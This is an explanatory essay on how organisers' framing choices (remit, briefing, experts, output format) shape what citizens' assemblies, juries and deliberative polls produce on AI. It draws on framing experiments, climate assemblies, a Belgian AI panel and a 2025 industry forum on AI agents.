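# How the framing of public deliberation about AI shapes what participants produce

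## Public deliberation about AI and the decisions that frame it

Public deliberation brings ordinary people together to learn about a political question, discuss it and report what they think should be done. Governments have used it on electoral reform, abortion, hospital sites and nuclear power. In recent years governments, researchers and AI companies have also used it on artificial intelligence. Most of these exercises use a mini-public, a group of participants whom organisers pick by lot or by sampling so that the group resembles a population.

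Before the members of a deliberative group meet, organisers have decided what to ask them, what they will read, which experts they will hear and what form their answer must take. Anyone who reads the group's report as "what the public thinks about AI" needs to know how much of it resulted from those decisions.

### Four kinds of exercise

A citizens' assembly is a larger mini-public, typically of 40 to 150 people, that meets over several days and writes recommendations. *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė's chapter in a 2020 OECD report, describes the usual process. Members first hear from experts, interest groups and people affected by the issue. They then weigh the options with trained facilitators and vote on recommendations, often with a minority report attached. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered five topics this way, and its recommendations led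 the government to call a referendum on the constitution's abortion clause.

A citizens' jury does the same work faster and with fewer people, typically 12 to 25, who hear witnesses and answer a set question. Ned Crosby and the Jefferson Center developed the method in the United States in 1971. In 2018, health service bodies in the Forest of Dean, an English district, asked a jury to choose between possible sites for a hospital.

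The deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford in 1988, produces a table of participants' opinions before and after deliberation rather than a collective text. Researchers survey a sample of people, brief them, let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again, usually alongside a control group that did none of this. Most deliberative polls have been academic experiments, though governments sometimes commission them. In 2017 the South Korean government convened 471 people for three days to consider whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, and followed their advice to resume.

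A public-input project gathers public views to guide how a developer trains, tests or governs an AI model. The term covers any project with this purpose, whether it is a deliberative poll, an online survey or something else. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) lists projects at most of the leading companies: Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, OpenAI's grant programme Democratic Inputs to AI, Meta's Community Forums and Google DeepMind's STELA. In Anthropic's 2023 project, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI system to follow.

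The averages in the table come from Česnulaitytė's count of 289 exercises, all commissioned by public authorities. The latest version of the same database (OECD, 2023) lists more than 600 examples.

| Exercise | Average size | Average meeting time | Usual commissioner | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 people | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Governments | Detailed recommendations |
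| Citizens' jury | 34 people | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Governments at every level | Recommendations or a choice between options |
| Deliberative poll | 226 people | 1.6 days in a row | Researchers, sometimes governments | Survey answers before and after |
| Public-input project | Varies | Varies | AI developers | Principles, ratings or opinions for use in a model's rules |

The first row is based on only six assemblies. The jury average is higher than the original American design would give because Česnulaitytė also counts Canadian and Australian panels of 36 to 45 people as juries. An exercise's name is a poor guide to its type here, as Česnulaitytė reclassified five exercises in Britain and Canada as juries although their organisers had called them assemblies.

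### What a frame is

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some considerations prominent and leaves others out. *Framing a Deliberation* (Barisione, 2012) applies this idea to mini-publics. There, a "deliberative frame" defines what the issue does and does not concern, what its essence is, what is at stake and which options exist. Once people accept that definition, they tend to accept related judgments about what caused the problem, who is responsible, whether those responsible deserve blame and what would put it right. Barisione calls the definition primary framing and the related judgments derivative framing.

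The political scientists Aubin Calvert and Mark Warren (2014) were concerned with frames that people no longer notice. According to Blue's summary in *From Facts to Frames*, they argue that people mistake a dominant frame for the way things are, when it is one contestable position among several. They argue that a group that takes such a frame for granted may drop options too early or settle into a forced consensus.

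Framing can mean two different things. The first is stating the same facts in different words. For example, a firm can report that its hiring software wrongly rejects 10 of every 100 qualified applicants, or that it correctly passes 90 of every 100. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that this kind of rewording can change people's preferences under uncertainty. The second is emphasising different considerations. One organiser might present hiring software as a question of discrimination, and another as a question of cost to small employers. Both presentations may be accurate, but they don't convey the same information.

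Someone who changes position because "10 rejected" has become "90 passed" has made a mistake, but someone who does so after hearing about discrimination for the first time may have learned something. Most framing decisions in public deliberation are of the second kind, which makes their effects harder to call errors and harder to spot.

Barisione's worked example is Tomorrow's Europe, a 2007 deliberative poll that brought 367 people from 27 countries to Brussels. Opposition to raising the retirement age fell from 66% to 42%, the largest shift in the questionnaire. The briefing emphasised demographics, although it looked fair, with arguments for and against four approaches to pensions set out in parallel columns. It opened with Europe's ageing population and the burden on a shrinking workforce, and both entries in its "Facts" column were demographic. Of its 18 arguments, only the last four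 touched on fairness to people who had worked hard, physically demanding jobs or the risks of private saving. The setting reinforced this framing. Participants met in the offices of the European institutions, and the think tank that drafted the briefing described itself as committed to European integration. Barisione calls the frame that comes from the setting, rather than the documents, a "meta-frame".

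Every argument in the briefing had a counterargument, but nearly all of them assumed that the problem with pensions is their cost. The briefing lacked a counterframe, meaning a rival account of what the issue is about, such as one that treats pensions as a reward people have earned.

Barisione does not claim to know whether the frame changed participants' opinions. Better arguments may have persuaded them instead, and only an experiment designed for the purpose could separate the two explanations. The analysis does not depend on bad faith, since a frame can steer a discussion even when the procedure has no visible flaw, no participant notices and no organiser intends it. There is still some reason to worry, because *Psychological Phenomena in Democratic Deliberation* (Richards, Morrell and colleagues, 2022) reports that discussion can cancel the effect of frames, but not when all participants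 have received the same one.

### From commission to report: an assembly on AI in hiring

Suppose a labour ministry commissions a citizens' assembly on AI in hiring. Employers use software to rank CVs and score recorded interviews, some rejected applicants are angry about it, and the minister wants to know what the public would accept.

The first framing decision is the topic. Calling it "fair hiring" instead of "AI in hiring" would shift the focus from the software to the applicant and give members reason to compare the software with human recruiters, who have prejudices of their own. The name of the commissioner matters too, because members invited by a labour ministry will probably expect to talk about workers' rights, while those invited by a technology ministry might not.

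Organisers then set the remit, which is the question participants will consider and its limits. "How should employers use AI in hiring?" presupposes that they should use it. "Should employers be allowed to let software reject an applicant?" lets participants answer no, but doesn't cover software that only ranks applicants. *Framing Questions for Dialogue and Deliberation* (Barnes, 2026) treats dialogue, deliberation and joint decision as distinct phases that need their own guiding questions. A question that gets strangers talking on the first morning may well be useless for a vote.

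Organisers also have to choose what period the assembly will consider. If it considers the hiring software that employers use now, its members can discuss notices to applicants, audits and appeals. If it considers the labour market of 2045, when AI agents might apply for jobs on people's behalf and other agents might interview them, members are more likely to discuss what work is for and who should control it. Both are proper subjects, but a ministry that must draft a regulation within months can do more with the first.

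Much of the influence that the official question appears to have comes from the examples participants hear. Suppose the opening session features a woman whose CV was rejected by hiring software because of a gap she had spent in hospital. Members can return to her case all weekend, and it raises questions of explanation and appeal. If the session opened instead with a bakery owner facing 900 applications for one post, the case they returned to would be about handling a large number of applicants.

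In the briefing, organisers select facts, experts, policy options and the arguments for each, all of which are on Barisione's checklist of places to look for a frame. A computer scientist will tend to explain error rates and how to reduce them, while an employment lawyer will talk about liability and a union official about who holds power over whom. If the assembly heard only from computer scientists, it would come away thinking that AI in hiring is a technical problem, even if those experts disagreed with each other. In *Framing and power in public deliberation with climate change*, Blue and Dale (2016) found from running such events that organisers make some of these choices without fully realising it. They regard the choices as an exercise of power whether or not anyone notices them, and add that technical framings tend to prevail over others.

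Organisers can show participants more than one way to frame an issue. For a one-day event on water and climate change in Alberta, Blue and a colleague wrote a guide that presented climate change as a problem that people can solve by cutting emissions, as an issue of justice, and as a force of nature beyond human control. Participants began the day by standing in the part of the room that matched their view. Most chose the first and only two chose the third, but all of them had seen that there was more than one view. The hiring assembly could open in the same way.

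The form of output limits what participants can express, however good their discussion is. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that a deliberative poll collects considered opinions, but only on options that somebody else has written. Online tools such as Polis instead let participants submit their own short statements and vote on one another's. If the ministry asks its assembly to choose among four draft rules and none of them is a ban, the result will not show that a majority wants one, whereas an assembly that writes its own recommendations can include a ban.

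The final decision is who receives the recommendations. The ministry can change employment regulations, but it has little say over how a foreign company trains the model inside the software. Arrangements also differ in how much authority the commissioning body gives up, and Ovadya and colleagues rank them on this basis. At the lowest level where it gives up any, the body chooses the remit and interprets the output as it likes. At the next level, participants produce a decision specific enough to carry out, which takes effect unless the body amends or vetoes it through a procedure fixed beforehand. At a higher level still, the decision is binding. The OECD's 2021 evaluation guidelines include the more modest criteria that the mandate and the intended use of the recommendations be clear.

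In practice, the body commissioning a deliberation often works backwards from what it can change. A ministry that knows it can amend only one regulation will write a remit about that regulation, pick a near date and ask for recommendations in a form its lawyers can use.

### How to judge what comes out

A frame can change the result of a deliberation without making it worse. To judge whether the result is worse, it helps to have standards that apply to any exercise on AI, whoever paid for it. Five standards cover most of what matters.

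The most familiar product of deliberation is a better understanding of the issue. Richards and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that deliberation improves participants' knowledge, and in Tomorrow's Europe the share of correct answers to nine factual questions rose from 39% to 55%. However, organisers write these tests and ask about the facts they think are relevant. Members of an assembly on hiring could score very well on how CV-ranking software works without ever learning what legal rights rejected applicants already have.

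This is why the range of considerations needs a separate measure. *How Deliberation Happens: Enabling Deliberative Reason*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, treats a fuller range of relevant reasons as the mark of good group reasoning. The damage from a narrow frame should also be most visible in this range. A third standard is whether the group gives reasons for its recommendations. A reader given only the demand "Ban automatic rejection" cannot tell what the group would say about software that rejects applicants but lets them appeal. The reader could tell if the group added that nobody should lose a job to a decision they cannot contest.

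The fourth standard is specificity. A recommendation such as "employers must tell applicants when software has rejected them, and offer a human review within two weeks" commits employers to particular actions, unlike "AI in hiring should be fair." Detailed recommendations take time, and Česnulaitytė puts the average minimum at four days. A group that spends its time drafting has less left to widen the range of what it considers, so doing well on one of these two standards can easily mean doing worse on the other.

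The fifth is whether what participants produce fits a decision the recipient can make. A labour ministry can do little with even an elegant rule on how to train models, though a developer might adopt it.

Bächtiger and Lindell observe in *Benchmarking Deliberative Quality across Sites* that research on deliberation has never established threshold values for high and low quality. The five are therefore best used to compare one exercise with another.

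Whether the commissioner liked the result is not a criterion for judging a deliberation, though the two can be hard to separate in practice. In 2016 a citizens' jury in South Australia recommended against a nuclear waste facility. The government felt obliged to accept, and by 2022 the state had not convened another jury. *Risks and lessons from the deliberative wave* (2022), by Ryan, Parry and colleagues, includes an account of the case by Matt Ryan, a former deputy chief of staff to a premier of the state. He reports that people saw the jury as infiltrated by interest groups and not genuinely deliberative. If they were right, the jury may have done poor work, but the evidence for that would have to come from its recruitment and reasoning, since a jury with faultless recruitment could also have rejected the facility.

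The opposite case is probably more common and attracts less complaint. Barisione notes that institutions sometimes use deliberation to seek popular endorsement of policies they have already settled on, and a narrow frame is very useful for that purpose. Fit therefore has to mean that the recipient has the power to act on the answer, even if the answer is to stop. An assembly that tells the labour ministry to forbid automatic rejection is asking for something the ministry has the power to do, even if the minister had hoped for a voluntary code.

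## Whether framing effects survive discussion

To separate the effect of the frame in Tomorrow's Europe from that of good arguments, researchers would have had to randomly assign participants to different frames. The groups would then have been alike on average in every other respect, so if their answers differed by more than chance would produce, the frame would be the cause. Researchers have run several experiments of this kind on how AI is framed, but mostly with people who read a short text alone and answered questions straight afterwards. Organisers of citizens' assemblies also need to know whether the effect lasts once people start talking to each other.

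### Reading about AI alone

In May 2024, researchers ran such an experiment in an online survey of American adults, using a sample that resembled the census in age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group of 1,330 then went straight to the questions. Another 829 people first read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, including more accurate diagnosis, more efficient work, facial recognition for public safety and personalised teaching. The remaining 877 read a 405-word article that covered the same topics unfavourably, including the concern that students might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers.

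The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's, on scales from 1 to 7.

| What the question measured | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected impact of AI on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Belief that the benefits outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
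| Importance of federal regulation | No significant change | +0.21 |
| Belief that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No significant change | +0.31 |
| Trust in science to solve problems | No significant change | −0.22 |

On the first three questions, the risks article had two to three times the effect of the benefits article. A shift of 0.80 points is 13% of the scale's range. The gap between readers of the two articles was larger, at 1.20 points on AI's expected impact and 0.91 on support for its development.

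The benefits article made people more enthusiastic about AI without reducing their support for regulating it. That may not hold for every kind of benefit. In another online experiment, which dealt only with AI's effects on the environment, favourable messages reduced support for regulation.

Each article covered several topics, so the results can't show whether the passage on jobs or the one on surveillance mattered more. The researchers also ended the survey for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no such cutoff, so the people left in the other two groups may have been more patient readers. This is a reason for some caution about the figures in the table, but less about the gap between the two articles, because both groups of readers had the same cutoff.

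Shorter messages have had much smaller effects. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) gave each respondent a single sentence, sometimes with a picture. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who saw no frame, 59% among those who read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity. The two experiments asked different questions three years apart, with the release of ChatGPT in between, so message length may not be the only reason their results differ. If length explains much of the difference, framing is a concern for mini-publics, whose members spend hours with their briefing.

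The largest set of tests comes from the FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three randomised surveys between July 2022 and March 2023. Respondents looked at a short message for at least 30 seconds, or saw none if they were in the control group, and then answered questions on subjects such as bias in AI and policies to control it. The first survey, with 1,557 people, compared definitions of AI and metaphors, one of which described AI as amplifying society's biases. The second gave 2,931 people either no message or one of 12 that argued for controlling AI in different terms, such as fairness, rights, justice or the government's responsibility. In the third, with 3,379 people, the messages started from everyday uses of AI such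 as spam filters and fraud alerts, and some added a passage on bias.

The institute wanted to find effective language for advocates, which limits what its tests can show about deliberation. All the messages concerned what AI is and how it can be biased, and none argued that regulation would do more harm than good, so the surveys compare ways of making one case and cannot show what happens when participants hear opposing cases. The institute counted a difference from the control group as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A survey that tests 12 messages on five outcomes makes 60 such comparisons, and about three would be significant by chance even if no message had any effect. A single significant result from such a survey is therefore weak evidence, and a message that affected several related outcomes would be more convincing.

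In August 2023, FrameWorks researchers also held six two-hour online sessions, each with six people, to see how participants used some of their frames when talking to one another. The sessions could show whether people picked up a phrase or ignored it, but not whether discussion strengthened or weakened a frame's effect on opinion, because the researchers did not randomly assign some people to discuss a frame and others only to read it.

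### What conversation does to a frame

James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson made that comparison in *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), though on a different subject. Their participants read an article about a proposal to limit the role of money in American election campaigns. One version emphasised free speech, which such limits might restrict, and the other emphasised the influence of special interests, which limits might reduce. Some participants gave their opinions without talking to anyone. The rest first discussed the proposal in small groups set up by the researchers. In some groups everyone had read the same version, and in others members had read different versions.

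Among people who did not talk, those who had read about special interests favoured the limits more than those who had read about free speech. Discussion among people who had read the same version did not reduce this difference, but discussion in the mixed groups eliminated it.

In the mixed groups, members' final opinions no longer depended on which article they had read, though they may still have differed from the opinions members would have held without reading anything. This is probably because someone who had read only about free speech heard about special interests from other members, so by the end everyone had encountered both frames. In a group whose members had all read about free speech, nobody could tell the others about special interests from the other article.

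If this explanation is right, encountering rival frames matters more than the discussion itself. *Deliberation and Framing*, a chapter in a 2018 Oxford handbook, goes further, arguing that citizens can get much of what deliberation offers by thinking through the competing frames that political parties give them. This works only on issues where parties compete, such as hospital funding or immigration, where most voters have heard opposing accounts of what the problem is. If no party has taken a distinctive position on software that ranks CVs, an assembly on AI in hiring needs another source of rival frames.

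Druckman and Nelson also found that the articles' effects had faded when they contacted participants again about ten days later. Mini-publics may benefit little from this fading. A deliberative poll asks for final opinions at the end of a weekend, when the briefing is fresh. A citizens' assembly lasts longer, but its members return every few weeks to the same remit and often to the same materials, so they keep encountering a frame whose effect would otherwise fade.

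### One briefing for everyone

Most mini-publics resemble the groups in which everyone had read the same article. All 100 members of the labour ministry's assembly would receive the same remit and information pack and hear the same witnesses in the same order. If the pack presents AI in hiring as a problem of error rates, members will bring that account to every table. Organisers rely on small-group discussion to bring out different views, but everyone in those discussions would have started from the same definition of the problem.

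The comparison is limited because Druckman and Nelson studied a single conversation about one American proposal, whereas assembly members talk for days with facilitators and hear opposing witnesses. Organisers also choose members from varied backgrounds. A recruiter, a warehouse worker and someone who has been out of work for a year will bring different concerns to a discussion of hiring software, even if they have read the same briefing pack.

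Newspapers, employers, friends and social media have shaped the concerns that participants bring. *Deliberative Distortions*, a study of opinion change in small-group discussion, emphasises that deliberation can undo some of the outside world's effects on people's attitudes. This fits well with the experiment on campaign money. Participants can correct one another's outside frames because those frames differ, but they have all read the same frame from the organisers. Discussion may therefore weaken the media's influence while leaving the organisers' influence largely intact.

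People sometimes resist a frame that their whole group has received. Price, Nir and Cappella (2005), in *Framing Public Discussion of Gay Civil Unions*, put 235 American citizens into 50 groups (17 conservative, 15 liberal and 18 mixed), randomly assigned each group a frame, and studied the conversations. Some groups discussed legal recognition for gay couples as a matter of marriage and special rights, and others as a matter of civil unions and equal rights. The effect of each frame depended on the group's politics. Talk of marriage tended to drive liberal and conservative groups further apart. Groups also said more in response to the frame their opponents favoured, and expressed more ambivalence about it, than in response to one they found congenial.

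A shared frame therefore has less effect when participants already have convictions that conflict with it. By 2005 most Americans had probably heard both sides of the argument about gay marriage and chosen one. Far fewer people have a settled view of what kind of issue hiring software is. In the May 2024 survey, a two-minute article shifted opinions on AI by as much as 0.80 points, which suggests they were easy to change at the time. People who have since used AI at work every day may be harder to sway, especially on the uses they know.

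### Whether good design can overcome a frame

Calvert and Warren are more optimistic about mini-publics than this evidence might suggest. Their 2014 chapter covers both the damage framing effects do and how mini-publics might overcome them. The case for optimism is that organisers decide who takes part, what participants read and how the discussion runs, which nobody controls in ordinary politics. They can therefore make sure that participants see frames that compete with the dominant one. Blue, who draws on their chapter, calls this framing for deliberation. It sets out several ways of seeing an issue so that people can weigh them, whereas framing to persuade fixes the preferred course of action in advance. Blue's example is the National Issues Forums, an American network that gives participants guides describing several approaches to a problem and the values behind each.

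The experimental evidence supports one part of this argument well. A guide that presents rival frames puts every member in roughly the position of someone in one of the mixed groups. Organisers could also copy the experiment more directly. Half of the hiring assembly could receive a pack about discrimination and the other half a pack about the costs of recruitment for small employers. Each table could seat members from both halves, so that everyone would have something to tell the others. But members would then rely on their neighbours for half of the material, and some neighbours would explain it badly.

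Recruiting a varied group is a weaker remedy. It works if some members already hold a rival frame and feel able to express it. Technical framings tend to prevail, as Blue and Dale observed. A cleaner who thinks hiring software is mainly about who has power over whom may say nothing after a morning of lectures on error rates.

The kind of competition between frames could also matter. Kadlec and Friedman (2009), in *Beyond Debate*, compared two ways of framing an issue for group discussion. Public Agenda, the research organisation behind the project, set out to test the hypothesis that people talk more productively when they start from a range of approaches than from the two opposed sides of a conventional debate. For the hiring assembly, a debate between "ban it" and "allow it" would satisfy a demand for balance, but both sides might take for granted that the software is the problem. With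 a third approach, participants could start from how employers hire people in general and ask which parts of that process need to change.

Barisione's second condition, besides the presence of counterframes, is that participants have a real chance to reframe the issue during the event. If members of the hiring assembly decide on the second day that they have been given the wrong question, they need some way to change it, or at least to answer a different one. Some evidence suggests that people can learn to reframe issues. In *Framing for Democracy*, Kadlec, Sprain and Carcasson (2012) gave student groups an issue in an adversarial frame, and those with more experience of deliberation were better able to recast it in a form that suited joint problem-solving. People picked by lot for a weekend will not have had that practice, so in a mini-public the reframing would fall mainly to facilitators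 hired by the organisers.

Calvert and Warren's argument therefore holds for mini-publics that present rival frames and let members revise the question, but not for discussion in general, even when organisers run it well.

### How to tell whether a frame mattered

Deliberative polls have the most developed method for measuring how far participants' opinions changed, and it is easy to mistake its result for a measure of framing. Researchers subtract the change in the control group's answers from the change in the participants' answers:

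effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose support for a ban on automatic rejection rises from 40% to 62% among participants in a poll on AI in hiring. Over the same weeks, it rises from 41% to 46% among the controls, perhaps because of a news story about a rejected applicant. The participants' support rose by 22 points, but 5 of those points would probably have come anyway, so the estimated effect is 17 points. The subtraction also accounts for the groups' slightly different starting levels. It assumes that opinion in both groups would have moved by the same amount without the event.

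Researchers can make the same comparison over longer periods. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* surveyed a control group after a weekend of deliberation and again about a year later, and found that participants and controls voted differently at the end of that year.

The 17 points in the example are the effect of the whole package, which includes the invitation, the briefing, the experts, the small groups and knowing that someone will ask for an opinion at the end. The frame is part of that package, but every participant received it and no control did, so the estimate cannot separate its effect from the rest. To isolate it, the researchers would need a second set of participants who went through the same event with a different frame. The figures below, which are also invented, add one.

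| Group | Before | After | Change | Change minus that of controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with a briefing on discrimination | 40% | 62% | +22 | +17 |
| Participants with a briefing on small employers' costs | 40% | 48% | +8 | +3 |
| Controls | 41% | 46% | +5 | – |

The effect of the frame is the difference between the two sets of participants, 17 − 3 = 14 points. It would be the same without the controls, since 22 − 8 is also 14. If support had reached 62% with both briefings, the package would still have had an effect of 17 points, but the choice of frame would have had none. Conversely, a frame could have a strong effect in a poll where average opinion hardly moved, if it cancelled out the effect of the discussion.

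Researchers have measured some parts of deliberation separately. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two such experiments, including one that Cynthia Farrar and colleagues ran around New Haven, Connecticut, and published in 2010. Half of the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns and then the future of the local airport, while the other half discussed the topics in reverse order. The researchers surveyed participants between the two sessions, when only half had discussed each topic. Discussion had a larger effect on views about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, than on views about the airport, which was already a local controversy. This design separates the effect of discussion from that of the reading and anticipation before it, but it does not measure the effect of framing, because both halves had the same briefing.

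The strongest evidence comes from randomly assigning whole groups, not just individual readers, to different frames. People who talk to one another influence one another, so answers from ten people at one table provide less information than answers from ten strangers. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of participants by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. With 100 people at ten tables and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so the participants count as about 36 independent people. A single assembly is therefore too small to detect anything but a large effect. Members also mix at lunch and in plenary sessions, which exposes them to both frames and makes the effect look smaller than it was.

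The next best design has one group judge several cases. The hiring assembly could consider the woman whose CV the software rejected because of a hospital stay, and then the bakery owner with 900 applications. Since the same people judge both, a difference in their answers cannot come from who was recruited. It could come from the order, because members who have just defended the woman may judge the bakery owner more harshly. Half of the tables should therefore take the cases in reverse. The cases must also be similar in substance. If a group wants stricter rules for AI in cancer diagnosis than for AI in film recommendations, the greater harm of a wrong diagnosis would probably explain the difference without any framing effect.

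Comparisons between separate exercises provide weaker evidence because the exercises usually differ in several ways at once. Blue and Dale describe two face-to-face climate panels from the same research programme in Alberta. The Edmonton panel treated climate change as a matter of energy and emissions, and had a clear link to existing policy decisions. The other was the one-day event on water, whose organisers wanted to include rural people and had no such decision to inform. If the Edmonton panel had produced more practical recommendations, the reason might have been its frame, the prospect of a real decision, or the people who took part. Such comparisons are more persuasive when a pattern recurs across many exercises that share a frame but little else.

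Observation of a single exercise, such as Barisione's study of Tomorrow's Europe, comes last because it offers no other frame for comparison. An observer can still collect useful evidence by asking members to write down what they think the issue is about, once before they receive any materials and again at the end. If the hiring assembly's members begin with 20 different answers and finish with the one on the first page of the briefing, the frame has probably had an effect. Recordings of the discussion can then show whether anyone offered an alternative and how the others responded.

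## How the question sets the range of answers

All the members of a mini-public work from the same remit, so unlike the mixed groups in Druckman and Nelson's experiment, they can't fill its gaps by telling one another what they have read. A remit can limit the answers if its question leaves out a subject or if the organisers write the possible answers beforehand.

### Open and closed remits

Two national assemblies on climate change show both kinds of limit. In *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*, Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) compared Climate Assembly UK with France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate, after members of their team had observed both. They call a deliberation closed when organisers fix its topics, evidence and options in advance, and open when participants can shape them.

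| | Climate Assembly UK (2020) | French convention (2019–2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Six committees of the House of Commons | President Macron |
| Members | 108 | 150 |
| Meetings | Three weekends in person, three online | Seven sessions in person, three weekends online |
| Budget | £560,000 | €5.4 million |
| Question | How to reach net zero emissions by 2050, as the law requires | How to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in the spirit of social justice" |
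| Who wrote the options | Mostly expert advisers | Mostly members, with expert and legal help |
| Output | About 50 recommendations | 149 measures |

Both questions took an emissions target as given, but the French one allowed a wider range of answers. "At least" let members go beyond the target, and "social justice" made it part of their job to consider who would pay. The French wording came out of the Yellow Vest protests, which were set off by a planned rise in the carbon tax. A civil society group negotiated the question with the government. In Britain, the committees based the question on a law that the government had just introduced.

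The two assemblies differed more in how members reached their answers. In the British group on land travel, 36 members ranked three scenarios that experts had written. First choices split evenly between two of them, so the final report combined those two and recommended ending sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and cutting car use by 2–5% per decade. It left out the third scenario's larger cut of 10% per decade. Because members had to rank whole scenarios, nobody can tell which features they liked.

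The same group then said whether it agreed with each of 15 policy options, and it agreed with most. Demski and colleagues suspect that acquiescence bias, people's tendency to agree with any statement in a survey, explains some of this. They also found that the report presented experts' phrases as members' opinions. One speaker's slide read "Air quality will also improve quickly", and the report listed "air quality will improve quickly" as a point members had made.

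British members could propose their own recommendations in the last session, and the assembly backed 39. Two proposals to reach net zero before 2050 failed to win a majority. Members had heard no evidence for an earlier date and had spent the whole assembly planning for 2050, so the votes were not an informed rejection of faster action.

The French group on consumption, which had 28 members, started from broad themes, suggested speakers, and then drafted, ranked, dropped and rewrote its measures over several sessions. Members began with emissions in France, but midway through they redefined the problem to consider people's carbon footprints, which include emissions from making imported goods. The information booklet had introduced the idea, but members worked out for themselves what to do with it. Their final measures included a carbon score on all consumer products and a ban on advertising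 the most polluting ones. Lawyers advised on the legal text, and members decided the final wording.

This freedom also caused problems. Facilitators did little to steer the discussions, and members chose their own tables, often sitting with people like themselves. A discussion of the carbon tax disappeared from the programme after some members objected, and it is unclear whether the rest agreed. Several members of the consumption group wanted to discuss whether the economic system itself had to change, but they had no structured way to do so. Politicians also disliked many of the bolder measures. According to research that Demski and colleagues cite, the French state has carried out 20% of the measures as written and 51% in part or in modified form, and has abandoned or not yet acted on 22%.

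The question does not explain all the differences between the two assemblies. The French convention had several times the budget and more time. The British organisers balanced their sample by attitude to climate change and the French did not, so the French members favoured climate policies more than their compatriots did. Demski and colleagues also looked most closely at travel in one country and consumption in the other. The evidence from inside the British assembly is better because readers can trace a phrase or a scenario from an expert's slide to the final report. Even there, the remit did not control everything, since fairness became one of the members' main principles although the question did not mention it.

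### A broad question about where AI should go

While Belgium chaired the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024, its foreign ministry brought together 60 Belgians, chosen by lot, for three weekends between February and April. The participants were asked what they thought of the "further evolution and development" of AI in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what Europe's political and private organisations should concentrate on over the next five years. The organisers asked for broad "visions" rather than detailed recommendations.

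For *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed all three weekends of the panel. The organisers had described it as a place to voice opinions and concerns about AI's development and to propose a direction for the EU. Petit and Oleart argue that this description assumed AI would keep developing, which put any challenge to that development outside the panel's task. The organisers also stressed that Europe was "lagging behind" the United States and China. The working groups' themes included Europe's position in the world, its autonomy, defence and security, which encouraged members to think of AI as a contest between powers. The panel produced nine key messages. Petit and Oleart counted 14 references to concerns about risk in the accompanying texts, but found that the visions prioritised European leadership in a global race. They describe the proposals as abstract and friendly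 to business.

The panel's own text, which the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU published in 2024 as *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*, supports part of this description. Much of it is abstract, such as the message that AI should help people without replacing them, which hardly anyone would dispute. The key message on the economy consists partly of questions, such as "Different taxation?", that members left for others to answer.

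Yet the same document contains specific ideas. Members suggested a minimum age for some AI applications, with access through official apps such as Itsme, which Belgians use to prove their identity. They proposed a label for AI-generated works that would credit the artists whose work the AI drew on, and a licensing system under which AI users would need permission to use existing works. They also mentioned a robot tax to pay for retraining. Most of these ideas appear under the heading "avenues to explore". The members could evidently think of specific measures, but because the organisers had asked for visions, these remained suggestions that no one had to accept or reject.

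Petit and Oleart write that calls for private investment, low taxation and public-private partnerships dominated the panel's economic proposals. But members also warned that a few companies, such as OpenAI, held too much power over AI, and that such monopolies could endanger democracy. The organisers' frame is easier to see in what members wanted done about this. They complained largely that the companies were not European, and asked how the EU could raise several hundred billion euros to compete. If members had started from workers' bargaining power or competition law, they might have had the same worry but asked for something else.

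It is harder to say whether the remit suppressed opposition to AI itself. The members opened their text with a participant's poem that includes the line "The genie is out of the bottle". Perhaps the organisers' framing led them to see AI as unstoppable, or perhaps they arrived with that view, as many people would have a year after ChatGPT became widely known. Asking members on the first morning whether any kinds of AI should not be built at all would have helped to settle this.

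### Six companies ask how people want to use agents

In November 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the Industry-Wide Forum, a deliberative poll with 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The companies behind the forum (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) wanted answers they could use in their products. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists two guiding questions: "How should AI agents be used?" and "Where do users see the most value in AI agents?"

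Someone who thinks agents should not handle money can say so in answer to the first question, but the second asks only about benefits. Both are wider than a question Meta put to an earlier forum in October 2024. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), that question was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" Participants could discuss how an agent should take the initiative, but the question presupposed that it should.

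Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced that participants would consider policy and product decisions that involve difficult trade-offs. The published findings give an idea of the choices:

- whether an agent needs the user's approval before it completes an action
- whether people should know when they are dealing with an agent
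- whether agents should adapt to a user's culture or behave the same everywhere
- whether an agent that adapts should ask users about their norms or infer them from location and language.

A product team could act on an answer to any of these. By the standard of fit, this is a well-made remit.

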